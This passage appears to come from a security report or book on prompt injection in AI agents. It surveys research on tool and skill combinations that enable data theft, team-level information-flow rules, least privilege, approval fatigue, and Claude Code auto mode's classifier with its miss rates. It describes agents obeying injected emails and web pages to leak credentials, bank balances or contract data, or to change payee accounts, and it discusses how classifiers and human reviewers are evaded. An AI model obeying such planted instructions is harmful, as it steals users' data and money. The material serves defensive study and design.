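Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured how common each capability is among public MCP servers. They collected 1,360 servers, with 12,230 tools in total, from two hosting platforms and a public list. To make testing practical, they included only servers that a user can start with a single command.

They looked for three kinds of tool, which closely match the trifecta:

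- ingestion tools, which fetch text from outside sources that an attacker might control, such as web pages or social media posts;
- private-access tools, which read local files, messages or other personal data;
- network tools, which can send text to an outside recipient.

The researchers used a language model to label every tool with the capabilities it appeared to have, based on its description and inputs. Three reviewers checked the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. This left 5,666 tools that looked risky. The researchers then ran these tools in the code editor Cursor, using fake secrets and other planted data where they could, and checked the logs to see whether each tool did what its description suggested. They confirmed at least one capability in 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the full set.

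| Confirmed capability | Tools | Servers with at least one such tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | 487 | 128 |
| Private access | 406 | 155 |
| Network sending | 190 | 96 |
| Any of the three | 1,062 | 370 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

Only two of the tools have all three capabilities of the trifecta on their own. One of them can run any command on the user's computer, so it can fetch a web page, read a file and upload it. But tools can also complete the trifecta together, and there are about 37.6 million ways to choose one tool for each capability (487 × 406 × 190).

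Servers also tend to specialize in complementary capabilities. Of the email and communication servers, 37% had a network tool, while 28% of social media servers had an ingestion tool and 29% of software development and testing servers had a private-access tool. A user who wants an agent to follow the news, work on local files and send email needs a server from each group.

The risk grows quickly with the number of servers. By a rough calculation from the census figures, a single server picked at random has about a 0.15% chance of having all three capabilities. The chance that a random set of servers has all three between them is about 5% for five servers, 21% for ten, and 60% for twenty.

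### What the census cannot show

This calculation assumes that people pick servers at random. In practice, they look for tools that complement each other, so the real figures could be higher, but Zhao and colleagues had no data on which servers people install together. Many agents also come with their own tools for reading files and fetching web pages, which the census does not count. But many of these servers may have few users, and a dangerous combination does no harm if nobody installs it. Of the 370 servers with a risky tool, 82 had more than 100 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity.

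The count of risky tools is probably too low. About 30% of the servers required accounts with outside services that the researchers could not obtain. Others needed complicated software, such as a database, or did not run reliably. Some of the 5,666 suspicious tools may have been left out of the count because nobody could test them. The official GitHub server that leaked private repositories had all three capabilities by itself, so more than two such servers may well be in common use.

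### Tests of assembled tools

Zhao and colleagues built ten of these combinations to test whether they leak data in practice. Nine were random combinations of popular tools from different servers, and the tenth used three tools from a single Microsoft 365 server. They set Cursor to run tools without asking for approval and gave it a routine request, such as fetching a web page. The page or email that Cursor retrieved contained the researchers' instructions.

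They tried each combination ten times. Nine of the ten combinations leaked private data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The combination that leaked data most often, in eight of its ten attempts, fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email through Gmail. The one that never leaked data consisted of a web scraper, a tool for reading work plans and a tool for naming folders in a record collection. Zhao and colleagues think this attack failed because the tools were so unrelated that the model was unlikely to use them together.

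The researchers knew which tools the agent had when they wrote the malicious text. A real attacker would often have to guess, although they could safely assume that an office assistant has web, file and email tools.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the tools. The combination of tools makes a theft possible, but the model largely determines how often it happens. Zhao and colleagues repeated the web, file and email attack with other models in five agent programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 attempts, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did in 75 attempts each. All three models are from 2025.

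In these tests, the attack came from content that legitimate servers retrieved, but a malicious server can provide the malicious text itself. In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) demonstrated this by adding fewer than 25 lines to an example weather server from Anthropic's documentation. The new lines contained instructions for the model and a tool that sent data to a website. The researchers connected this server and one for the bank Monzo to Claude Desktop.

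When the user asked for a weather forecast, Claude looked up the account balance and sent it to the website. The weather server had no access to the bank, but the agent did. Claude Desktop asked for confirmation at every step, and the researcher playing the user always agreed, so the demonstration depends on a careless user. It still shows that the bank's server can work correctly and lose its data to another server the user installed.

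### Single skills with all three capabilities

Many agents also use skills. A skill is a folder containing instructions, and often scripts and data, that the agent loads when a task calls for it. The agent follows the instructions and runs the scripts with the permissions its session already has. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one index listed more than 1.9 million public skill files as of June 2026.

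In *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), Pandey, Singh and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. They left out the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and those that nobody seemed to use. A language model read every file in each skill and listed what the skill could do, and an agent then ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox. The researchers found that 628 skills, or 10%, combined private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel. They did not observe any leaks.

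This share is much higher than in the MCP census, where only 2 of 1,360 servers had all three. One likely reason is that half of the skills contained evidence that they could run shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The studies also counted differently, since Pandey and colleagues counted what a skill's files suggested it could do, while the census counted only what a tool did when someone ran it. In the sandbox, about one skill in twelve used a shell, though a single run tests only part of what a skill can do.

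Screening for malicious skills would not solve the problem. Pandey and colleagues rated skills for exposure, meaning how much harm their capabilities could do, and judged four in five of the 1,621 skills with the two highest ratings to be benign. Users can't rely on a skill's own description either. The format has a field where the author can list the tools a skill uses, but only 770 of 6,061 skills had such a list, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. In at least one major agent, the field lets the skill use the listed tools without asking the user but doesn't restrict it to them.

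### Pairs of skills that pass inspection

Two skills that each pass inspection can be dangerous together. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) searched the text and code of 1,520 skills from the marketplace ClawHub for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. They defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. On their own, 651 skills had none of the forbidden combinations. Those skills form 211,575 pairs, and in 47,075 of the pairs (22.25%), the two skills together had at least one forbidden combination.

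Most of these warnings were false alarms. For example, the search could count a skill as sending data just because its documentation mentioned a website. One reviewer checked a sample of 200 warnings after seeing verdicts from two language models, which may have influenced the result. After weighting the results by how common each combination was, Wang and colleagues estimated that about 18% of the warnings were real risks. If overlapping warnings about the same pair are right or wrong together, about 4% of all pairs are risky.

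Wang and colleagues call one of their ten combinations the lethal trifecta, but it requires only two of the three capabilities: access to private data (both files and credentials) and a way to send data out. They treat untrusted content as part of how an attack arrives, not as a capability of a skill. The 6,996 pairs they flagged for this combination are therefore not a count of lethal trifectas. A pair can leak data to an attacker in the way Willison describes only if the agent also reads the attacker's text, perhaps through a third skill or its own browser.

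They also tested whether a dangerous pair of skills makes a model more likely to misbehave. They directly asked six models to download and run a program, and changed only which skills were installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 attempts with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with a pair that had the matching capabilities. The test didn't use prompt injections, but the results suggest that installing a dangerous pair gives an agent more ways to do harm without making it more likely to misbehave.

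### Finding the combinations that work

A pair of skills may have all the capabilities an attack needs but no way to pass data from one to the other. Li and colleagues therefore looked for complete paths, starting with 13,598 skills that ClawHub's security checks had labeled clean. Their program, KnotScryer, links one skill to another only if the agent can see the first skill's output, the agent can supply the second skill's input, and that input accepts the first skill's type of output. The skills' files must contain evidence for each condition. It then searches for chains of links along which private data or untrusted text could reach a forbidden action, such as sending data out or running code.

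KnotScryer found 612 such chains, and the researchers tested all of them on an isolated network with three agent programs and three models. They planted malicious text in a source that the first skill reads, gave the agent an ordinary task that used this skill, and allowed up to two attempts. On average, 79.2% of the chains ended in the forbidden action. Besides leaks, these actions included running an attacker's code and corrupting the agent's memory.

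Attacks worked far more often when the skills were checked for a path. With the same model, 85.6% of attacks using KnotScryer's chains worked, compared with 16.5% when Li and colleagues paired skills by risk labels alone and tested a random sample of 500 pairs. In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran unmodified pairs of public skills in a sandbox. They confirmed harm in 17.0% of the pairs chosen for complementary capabilities and 3.1% of random pairs.

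A Cisco scanner that inspects skills one at a time rated every skill as safe in 84 of the 612 chains. It flagged at least one skill in nearly all the others, but a warning about a single skill does not identify which other skills make it dangerous.

Li and colleagues also demonstrated one complete theft. An agent had one skill for reading an Outlook inbox and another for sending email. Its user asked it to check the inbox and handle whatever was needed. One message from the company's finance chief contained contract amounts. Another came from an attacker, who asked for this kind of information and named the sending skill. The agent used that skill to email the amounts and the suppliers' names to the attacker.

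Two skills were enough for the trifecta because an inbox contains both private data and untrusted content. When the researchers uninstalled the sending skill and repeated the test, the attack failed. The user could still read email with the agent but could no longer send it.

Wang and colleagues propose checking for dangerous combinations whenever a user installs a new skill. Their check takes less than a millisecond because it only compares lists of capabilities, but about four in five of its warnings would be wrong. KnotScryer is more accurate but slower, taking about 98 seconds to analyze 1,062 popular skills, not counting the time to read them. A typical user has far fewer skills, so a marketplace or an agent's developer could probably use the slower check.

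### A Rule of Two for teams

Developers can avoid giving one agent too many tools by dividing the work among several. For example, one agent reads email, another looks up company records and a third makes payments. Each has its own context window, so it counts as a separate session under Meta's rule and may comply on its own. But the agents have to pass text to each other to do the job, and an instruction hidden in an email can reach the other agents through that text.

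In November 2026, Alhindi extended the rule to whole teams. The method starts by labeling each function that an agent can call, such as reading the inbox or making a payment:

- U, if the function returns untrusted input;
- P, if it returns private data;
- C, if it changes state or sends something out.

These labels correspond to Meta's A, B and C, except that P doesn't cover sensitive systems. An agent has the labels of all the functions it can call.

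The next step is to draw an arrow from agent x to agent y whenever x can pass text to y. This happens if x can give y a task or a reply, or if x can write to a tool that y reads, such as a shared log. R(U) is then the set of agents that untrusted text can reach. It contains every agent that carries U and every other agent that the arrows lead to from there. R(P) is the set of agents that private data can reach in the same way. The team breaks the rule if:

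there is an agent a in R(U) ∩ R(P) that carries C

No agent that can change something or send something out may be one that both untrusted text and private data can reach. A single agent with all three labels fails this test because it belongs to both sets and carries C. The team rule therefore catches everything that checking each agent separately would catch, as well as dangers that arise only from connections between agents.

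Replies are easy to overlook when drawing the arrows. If an agent asks a helper to summarize a web page, an arrow runs back from the helper to the agent, because the summary is as untrustworthy as the page.

### The accounts-payable team

Alhindi built a team of five agents that pays suppliers' invoices for a small firm. The table shows how each agent does under the original rule and under the team rule.

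| Agent | Job | Labels | Alone | In the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email agent | Reads suppliers' emails | U | Passes | Passes |
| Invoice agent | Checks invoices against orders and receipts | P, C | Passes | Fails |
| Coordinator | Assigns the work and keeps the bank's list of payees | P, C | Passes | Fails |
| Approval agent | Approves payments | P, C | Passes | Fails |
| Payment agent | Makes payments | P, C | Passes | Fails |

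Each agent passes the rule on its own, because the only one that reads outsiders' text has no private data and can't change anything. In the team, the email agent passes text from the emails to the invoice agent, which can pass it on to the coordinator in a reply. The invoice agent also writes notes in the ledger, a shared record of who did what. The approval and payment agents read the ledger, so the text can reach them too. These four agents all have private data and property C, so the team breaks the rule. The email agent still passes because it lacks property C.

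To process an invoice, the team needs only four fields from the email: the invoice number, the order number, the total and the supplier's name. Alhindi therefore replaced the email agent with a parser, an ordinary program that extracts these fields or reports that the email is not an invoice. No language model reads the rest of the email. Untrusted text then reaches no agent, so R(U) is empty and the team passes. The other four agents keep all their permissions.

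This result depends on Alhindi's check treating the parser's output as safe, which it does because the parser passes on only checked fields. Short fields in a fixed format leave little room for an instruction, but they can still be false, so the invoice agent has to compare each total with the order. The parser also discards information the firm may want, so a supplier that really has changed banks would have to tell the firm another way.

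A parser does not help if the agents need the text itself, for example to summarize a customer's message. The developer then has to remove the connections through which the text arrives, or restrict every agent the text can reach so that each one either sees no private data or can't change or send anything. The diagram shows which agents are at risk and whether a particular change would help.

### Forty runs of each team

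Alhindi tested both versions of the team with a malicious email. It came from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the supplier's account, and contained a genuine invoice and a note asking any AI assistant to replace the supplier's bank account with a new one. The inbox also held two genuine invoices from other suppliers. The user asked the coordinator to process the inbox. Alhindi ran each team 40 times, restarting the system every time.

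In the original team, the note reached the coordinator in 23 runs, and in 7 of these the coordinator changed the supplier's account. In one run it also changed the other two suppliers' accounts. The attacker received no money during the test, because the team had approved each invoice with the old account before the change. But the next payment to the supplier would have gone to the new account.

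In the team with the parser, the note never reached an agent and no account changed. The 40 runs are too few to rule out a rare failure, but the main evidence for this team is its design, which gives the note no path to an agent however the model behaves.

The original team's results also show the difference between a possible attack and a likely one. The check correctly identified a path from a supplier's email to the list of payees, but the note reached the coordinator in only 58% of runs and had its intended effect in 18%. These rates are for one email and one model, GPT-4o mini, which is old and weak by current standards. A newer model might refuse more often, but the path would still exist.

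### What the team check requires

The check is reliable only if the diagram shows every connection. In Alhindi's system, every agent and tool runs in its own compartment, and the seL4 kernel allows only the connections that the developer specified before the system started. The check uses the same specification, so it can't miss a connection between the agents. Many other systems run all their agents in one process and let any agent send messages to any other. A developer can draw the diagram for such a system by hand, but may leave out a path, such as a shared folder.

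The developer also has to assign the labels correctly. If Alhindi had not labeled the inbox U, the original team would have passed. Omitting sensitive systems from P could cause a similar mistake with an agent that can delete records without reading them. The omission makes no difference in the accounts-payable team because every agent there that can act also sees private data.

The method works for teams whose members and connections stay the same, such as an accounts office or a support desk. It does not cover agents that create other agents as they work. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes a system that builds its diagram while the team is running. The system records messages, delegated tasks and tool calls, labels each with the sources that influenced it, and processes these records before the agents take any irreversible action. This extends data-flow tracking from one agent to several. *SafeFlow*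 also distinguishes dangers that are visible from a single agent's view from those that appear only when the steps of several agents are put together. The accounts-payable attack is the second kind, because the email agent only passes on a message and the coordinator only updates an account.

### Giving an agent only the functions it needs

Alhindi ran a separate experiment on least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. The experiment used a single agent and did not test the team rule. Its tasks came from the banking and messaging parts of AgentDojo. There were 249 combinations of a task and an attack, and 37 tasks without attacks. Alhindi ran each three times, first with an agent that could call every function and then with one that could call only the functions its task needed.

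| Result | All functions | Only the needed functions |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks completed during an attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |

Attacks became much rarer because most of them needed a function that the agent no longer had. The model still tried to follow the attackers' instructions, making 2,095 forbidden calls during the attacks, but the kernel blocked them all. The agent also completed fewer tasks (58%, down from 68%), sometimes because the model called an unavailable function that it did not need. With so few tasks, this drop could be due to chance.

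All the attacks that still worked used only functions that the user's task required. In about half of them, the agent needed to send money to pay a bill, and the attacker had it send money to the wrong account. Permission to call the payment function does not limit whom the agent pays. CaMeL and FIDES can prevent this by checking where the account number came from.

The 7% figure also depends on the model, which did not always carry out an attack correctly. To remove the effect of these errors, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call an attack needed. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases with all functions available, and in 67 (27%) with only the functions the task needed. The 27% figure is a better estimate of how many of these attacks would succeed if permissions were the only defense.

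Even 27% is a best case, because Alhindi took the permissions for each task from the benchmark's own solutions. A developer usually has to set permissions before knowing what the user will ask for, so would have to allow more functions. The experiment used GPT-4o mini and only two of AgentDojo's four parts, so the results may differ for newer models and other kinds of work.

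## Human approval and automated review in place of removal

Some tasks need all three of Meta's properties even after a designer removes every permission the agent can do without. Meta's rule allows this if a person or another reliable check supervises the agent. People disagree about how reliable that check must be. Willison (2025) argues in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"* that even 99% is a failing grade in application security. He had already said the same of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks in his original post on the trifecta.

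### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker needs only one success and can usually try again at little cost. If a defense blocks each attempt with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − qⁿ

At 95% blocking, 14 attempts give the attacker about a 51% chance. Better defenses raise the number of attempts but don't change the pattern:

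| Share of attempts blocked | Attempts for about an even chance | Chance of a success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 99.4% |
| 99% | 69 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 9.5% |

Even 693 emails are cheap for someone who can write to every employee of a large company.

Real attempts are not independent. A filter that has blocked an email once will probably block an exact copy, so repeating the same attack does worse than the formula predicts. An attacker who rewrites the email after each failure may do better. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that single prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and that the success rate rose to 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. That is below the 9.5% in the table, perhaps because some of the test scenarios were nearly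 impossible to attack successfully, but still at least fifty times the single-attempt rate.

### The Economist's case for tolerances

In September 2025, *The Economist* argued that AI engineers should expect failures and design for them. Engineers in Victorian England could not trust the quality of their iron, so they made their structures stronger than necessary. *The Economist* complained that AI engineers instead treat each failure as a bug that more training data or a better prompt will fix.

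Willison agreed with most of this, because language models are unpredictable, but he disagreed about security. He replied that if 1% of attacks get through, an attacker will find one of them. Bad iron fails more or less at random, but an attacker searches for a weak point to exploit.

Redundancy, or adding a second safeguard in case the first one fails, helps most when the two safeguards miss different attacks. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.25% of attacks get past both, and an attacker needs about 277 attempts for an even chance of success. But if the same wording fools both filters, the second adds nothing and 5% of attacks still get through. Filters trained on similar collections of known attacks are likely to share blind spots, and an attacker can search for those.

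*The Economist*'s advice works better for limiting damage than for detecting attacks. A spending limit like the one Willison recommends caps the loss no matter how cleverly the attacker words the prompt.

### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which appeared three weeks before Meta's rule, tested twelve published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing against a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated attacker. The team used adaptive attackers, which revise their attempts to suit the defense, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

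Every type of defense did poorly against adaptive attacks. Two defenses that add instructions or markers to the prompt let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist injections, the share let through rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks also beat three of four separate detectors more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem, which supports Willison's side of the argument about redundancy. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

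The study also included a public competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. A real product also faces many attackers, and only one of them has to succeed.

The automated attackers had some advantages that a real one might lack. For example, they could see how confident a detector was in each verdict. The models and defenses are also old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. But the study is still a good reason to distrust low attack success rates measured on a fixed set of attacks. Willison thought it was a strong argument for the Agents Rule of Two, but he did not share its authors' hope that reliable defenses would follow.

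### Approval fatigue

Human approval has a different weakness, known as approval fatigue. The more requests people see, the less attention they pay to each one. Claude Code originally asked users before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. According to Anthropic, fatigue appeared within weeks, and users approved about 93% of the requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate was 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but the comparison is only suggestive, since people may reject a plan simply because they want something else. Users' settings are stronger evidence. About 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter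 of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in code review. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The rise followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, which makes it less likely that better code from the agents caused it. Approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period.

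Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. A request to run a setup script gives the script's name but not what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. (Some reports had both problems.)

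Repeated approval is also a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. An agent that treats past approvals as permission for similar actions could therefore do things that nobody really decided to allow.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that let it work freely inside the project folder but blocked the network by default, approval requests fell by 84%. Experienced users deal with the requests by approving actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt the agent more. Anthropic points out that they must first notice that something is wrong. Even then, interruption is a weak defense against data theft, because a single web request can send the data before anyone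 reacts.

Asking people for approval less often does not guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could allow an action, forbid it or require the agent to ask first.

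The standing rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11 but gave the weakest protection. The share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with separate approval and 14.5 points lower than with the model. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked to do. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

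Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, and the model about 54%. That gap could easily be chance in a study of this size, but the result shows that human approval does not always do worse than a model. Paying attention was easier for the participants than it would be for a programmer reviewing the hundredth request of the day, because their day was short, more than a third of the actions were unwanted, and they had practiced on examples beforehand.

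### How auto mode reviews actions

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in Claude Code in March 2026, replaces most requests with automated review. It became the default for new sessions on most plans in August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that later versions start in it on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. A probe scans whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or a file. If the text looks like a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning to the agent's context window.
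2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules allow the safest kinds, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder.
3. A classifier, which is itself a language model, reviews everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It gives a quick yes or no, and reasons at length only about actions that the quick check flags.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

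The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Text on an attacker's web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and neither can a hijacked agent's arguments for an action. Two filters that read the same page might both fail on the same wording, but the classifier evaluates only the resulting action, so it is less likely to fail when the agent does.

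The same design hides the source of information from the classifier. If the agent uses a name or number that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether it came from a trusted record or an attacker's email. The classifier could miss the fake invoice that CaMeL and FIDES can stop, because a payment to the wrong account may look like what the user requested.

In Anthropic's first results, the quick check alone missed 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a separate sample of real work. Adding the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 5.7%. The full system also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the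 user had agreed to.

Lockdown Mode's fixed restrictions do not depend on this kind of judgment. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

### The test with 1,053 people

By August, Anthropic had evidence that most human review is not careful. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

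Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

Human review would have added little to the classifier, because people refused only 6 of the commands that auto mode allowed. Together, the two would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%.

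The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, since they had nothing to lose in a test environment, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, while noting the 11% it missed. He worries more about deliberate attacks. The planted commands resembled an agent's dangerous mistake, and a classifier that catches obvious mistakes may still miss an action that an attacker has designed to look normal.

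Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so other differences between the two groups could explain some of the gap.

### What 720 failed attacks show

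Anthropic's evidence on prompt injection is a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. They withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, so the company could not have prepared for them.

Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the 720 attempts were for each model or for all three together, but they must have been for each model, which makes 2,160 for the three Claude models. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex with full access, had an attack success rate of 19.03%. That matches 137 successes in 720 attempts, and no whole number of successes in 240 attempts gives the same percentage. With Codex's own automated reviewer switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 5.83%, or 42 in 720.

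If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. For large n, the answer is close to a simple formula known as the rule of three:

upper bound ≈ 3/n

The 0.4% bound given earlier assumes 720 independent attempts, but the test ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. If a model recognizes a particular trick once, it will probably recognize it every time, so the nine repeats add almost no information. In the extreme case, where all ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, the test contains only 72 independent results and the bound is about 4%.

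The truth lies somewhere between. Statisticians describe how alike the repeats are by a correlation ρ, which runs from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. With ten runs per scenario, the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information is:

effective n = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

If ρ were 0.5, the test would be equivalent to about 131 independent attempts, and the bound would be 2.3%. Nobody can estimate ρ from a test in which every run ended the same way. Pooling the three models' results doesn't help much, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios.

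The range matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. At a success rate of 0.4%, an attacker would need about 170 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 4%, 17 attempts would be enough, and that rate is close to the 5% of attacks missed by the filter in Willison's example, which blocks 95%. The true rate may be far below either figure, but this test alone can't show that.

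Even the 4% bound holds only for attacks like these, which the testers optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adapt to the three models in the results. By the standard of *The Attacker Moves Second*, this was a fixed test, the kind on which the twelve earlier defenses looked nearly perfect.

The test also provides little evidence of how well the classifier works. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. That left auto mode almost nothing to block, and the difference between two successes and none could be luck.

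Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, tested the classifier more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic which attacks the classifier had missed. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks it had kept secret. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic notes that these attacks were designed to find failures, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

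Together, these results make the best available case for *The Economist*'s view. If the agent obeyed 0.1% of attacks and the classifier missed 7% of the harmful actions that followed, only about one attack in 14,000 would succeed. This assumes the two failures are unrelated, but an attacker who knows about the classifier will look for an instruction that the agent accepts because it seems part of the job, and the classifier may allow the resulting action for the same reason.

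### Tests by outsiders

In August, Johann Rehberger attacked auto mode in a small test, running three variants five times each, with success rates between 60% and 80%, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Anthropic told him that auto mode was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company called it a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee".

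The result does not contradict the Trajectory Labs test, because the two measured different things. A few days after his first report, Willison (2026) added a correction in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, explaining that the attacker had arranged the agent's surroundings so that reasonable steps led to harm. Claude had not followed malicious instructions, so this was not a classic prompt injection. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt.

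A larger test in October points to a more general weakness. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six existing approval systems, including auto mode. On 682 programming tasks with a hidden danger, 275 of which involved injected instructions, harm occurred in 14.8% to 21.2% of tasks, depending on the system. On another 102 tasks, where the harm was hidden in a tool the agent had to run, the range was 35.3% to 94.1%. These figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it, because the test used another company's model as the agent and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier.

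The systems failed because they judged the text of a command and not its effects. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete temporary build files and compile the program again. The agent proposes the usual "clean" command. A file in each project defines what that command does, so it deletes only the temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another. A reviewer, human or model, who sees only the command can't distinguish the two cases. Willison had raised a similar concern in August about agents that run software packages from strangers.

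Wu and colleagues built an alternative called Caper. It runs each command in a sandbox, records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which servers it tried to contact, and gives this report to a model. If the model flags the command, Caper restores the sandbox to its earlier state. Harm fell to 6.7% on the larger set of tasks and 7.8% on the hidden ones. Caper blocked only 1% of harmless tasks that used the same commands.

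Caper, the most accurate reviewer in the comparison, works only because its designers first removed network access from its sandbox. Caper can restore a deleted file, but it can't retrieve data that has already reached an attacker.

### Whether automated review meets Meta's condition

Meta's rule, as Willison quotes it, applies until research makes it possible to "reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic suggested this point was near when he wrote that the August announcement could have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation.

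The evidence so far does not meet the condition. The models have become much more resistant to attacks since 2025, but the test in which no attack succeeded did not adapt its attacks to the models, and it can't rule out a success rate of a few percent. Anthropic says in its announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

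Some attacks also leave a classifier with nothing to detect. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but also told it to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model-based defenses check whether an action matches what the user wants, and the user had apparently asked for this one. Only blocking the network connection or storing the credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented the leak.

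It is unclear whether auto mode satisfies Meta's exception for supervised agents, because Meta does not say how reliable a substitute for human approval must be. If a person clicking through hundreds of requests qualifies, a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands should too. But the 13.6% result is a better reason to set a stricter standard for human approval than to accept a less reliable substitute.

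The harm a missed attack could do is a more useful guide. A coding agent that works on public code in a sandbox, with no valuable credentials and a short list of permitted websites, can reasonably run in auto mode because a miss would do little damage. The same miss rate would be unacceptable for an agent that can empty a bank account. That agent needs a fixed check, such as the invoice assistant's supplier list, with a person deciding only the exceptions.

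## Harms the rules miss and uses they rule out

Both rules deal with attackers who hide instructions in something an agent reads. An agent can do harm in other ways, sometimes with only two of the three properties and sometimes without an attacker.

| Harm | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text causes a false answer | Not covered | Not covered |
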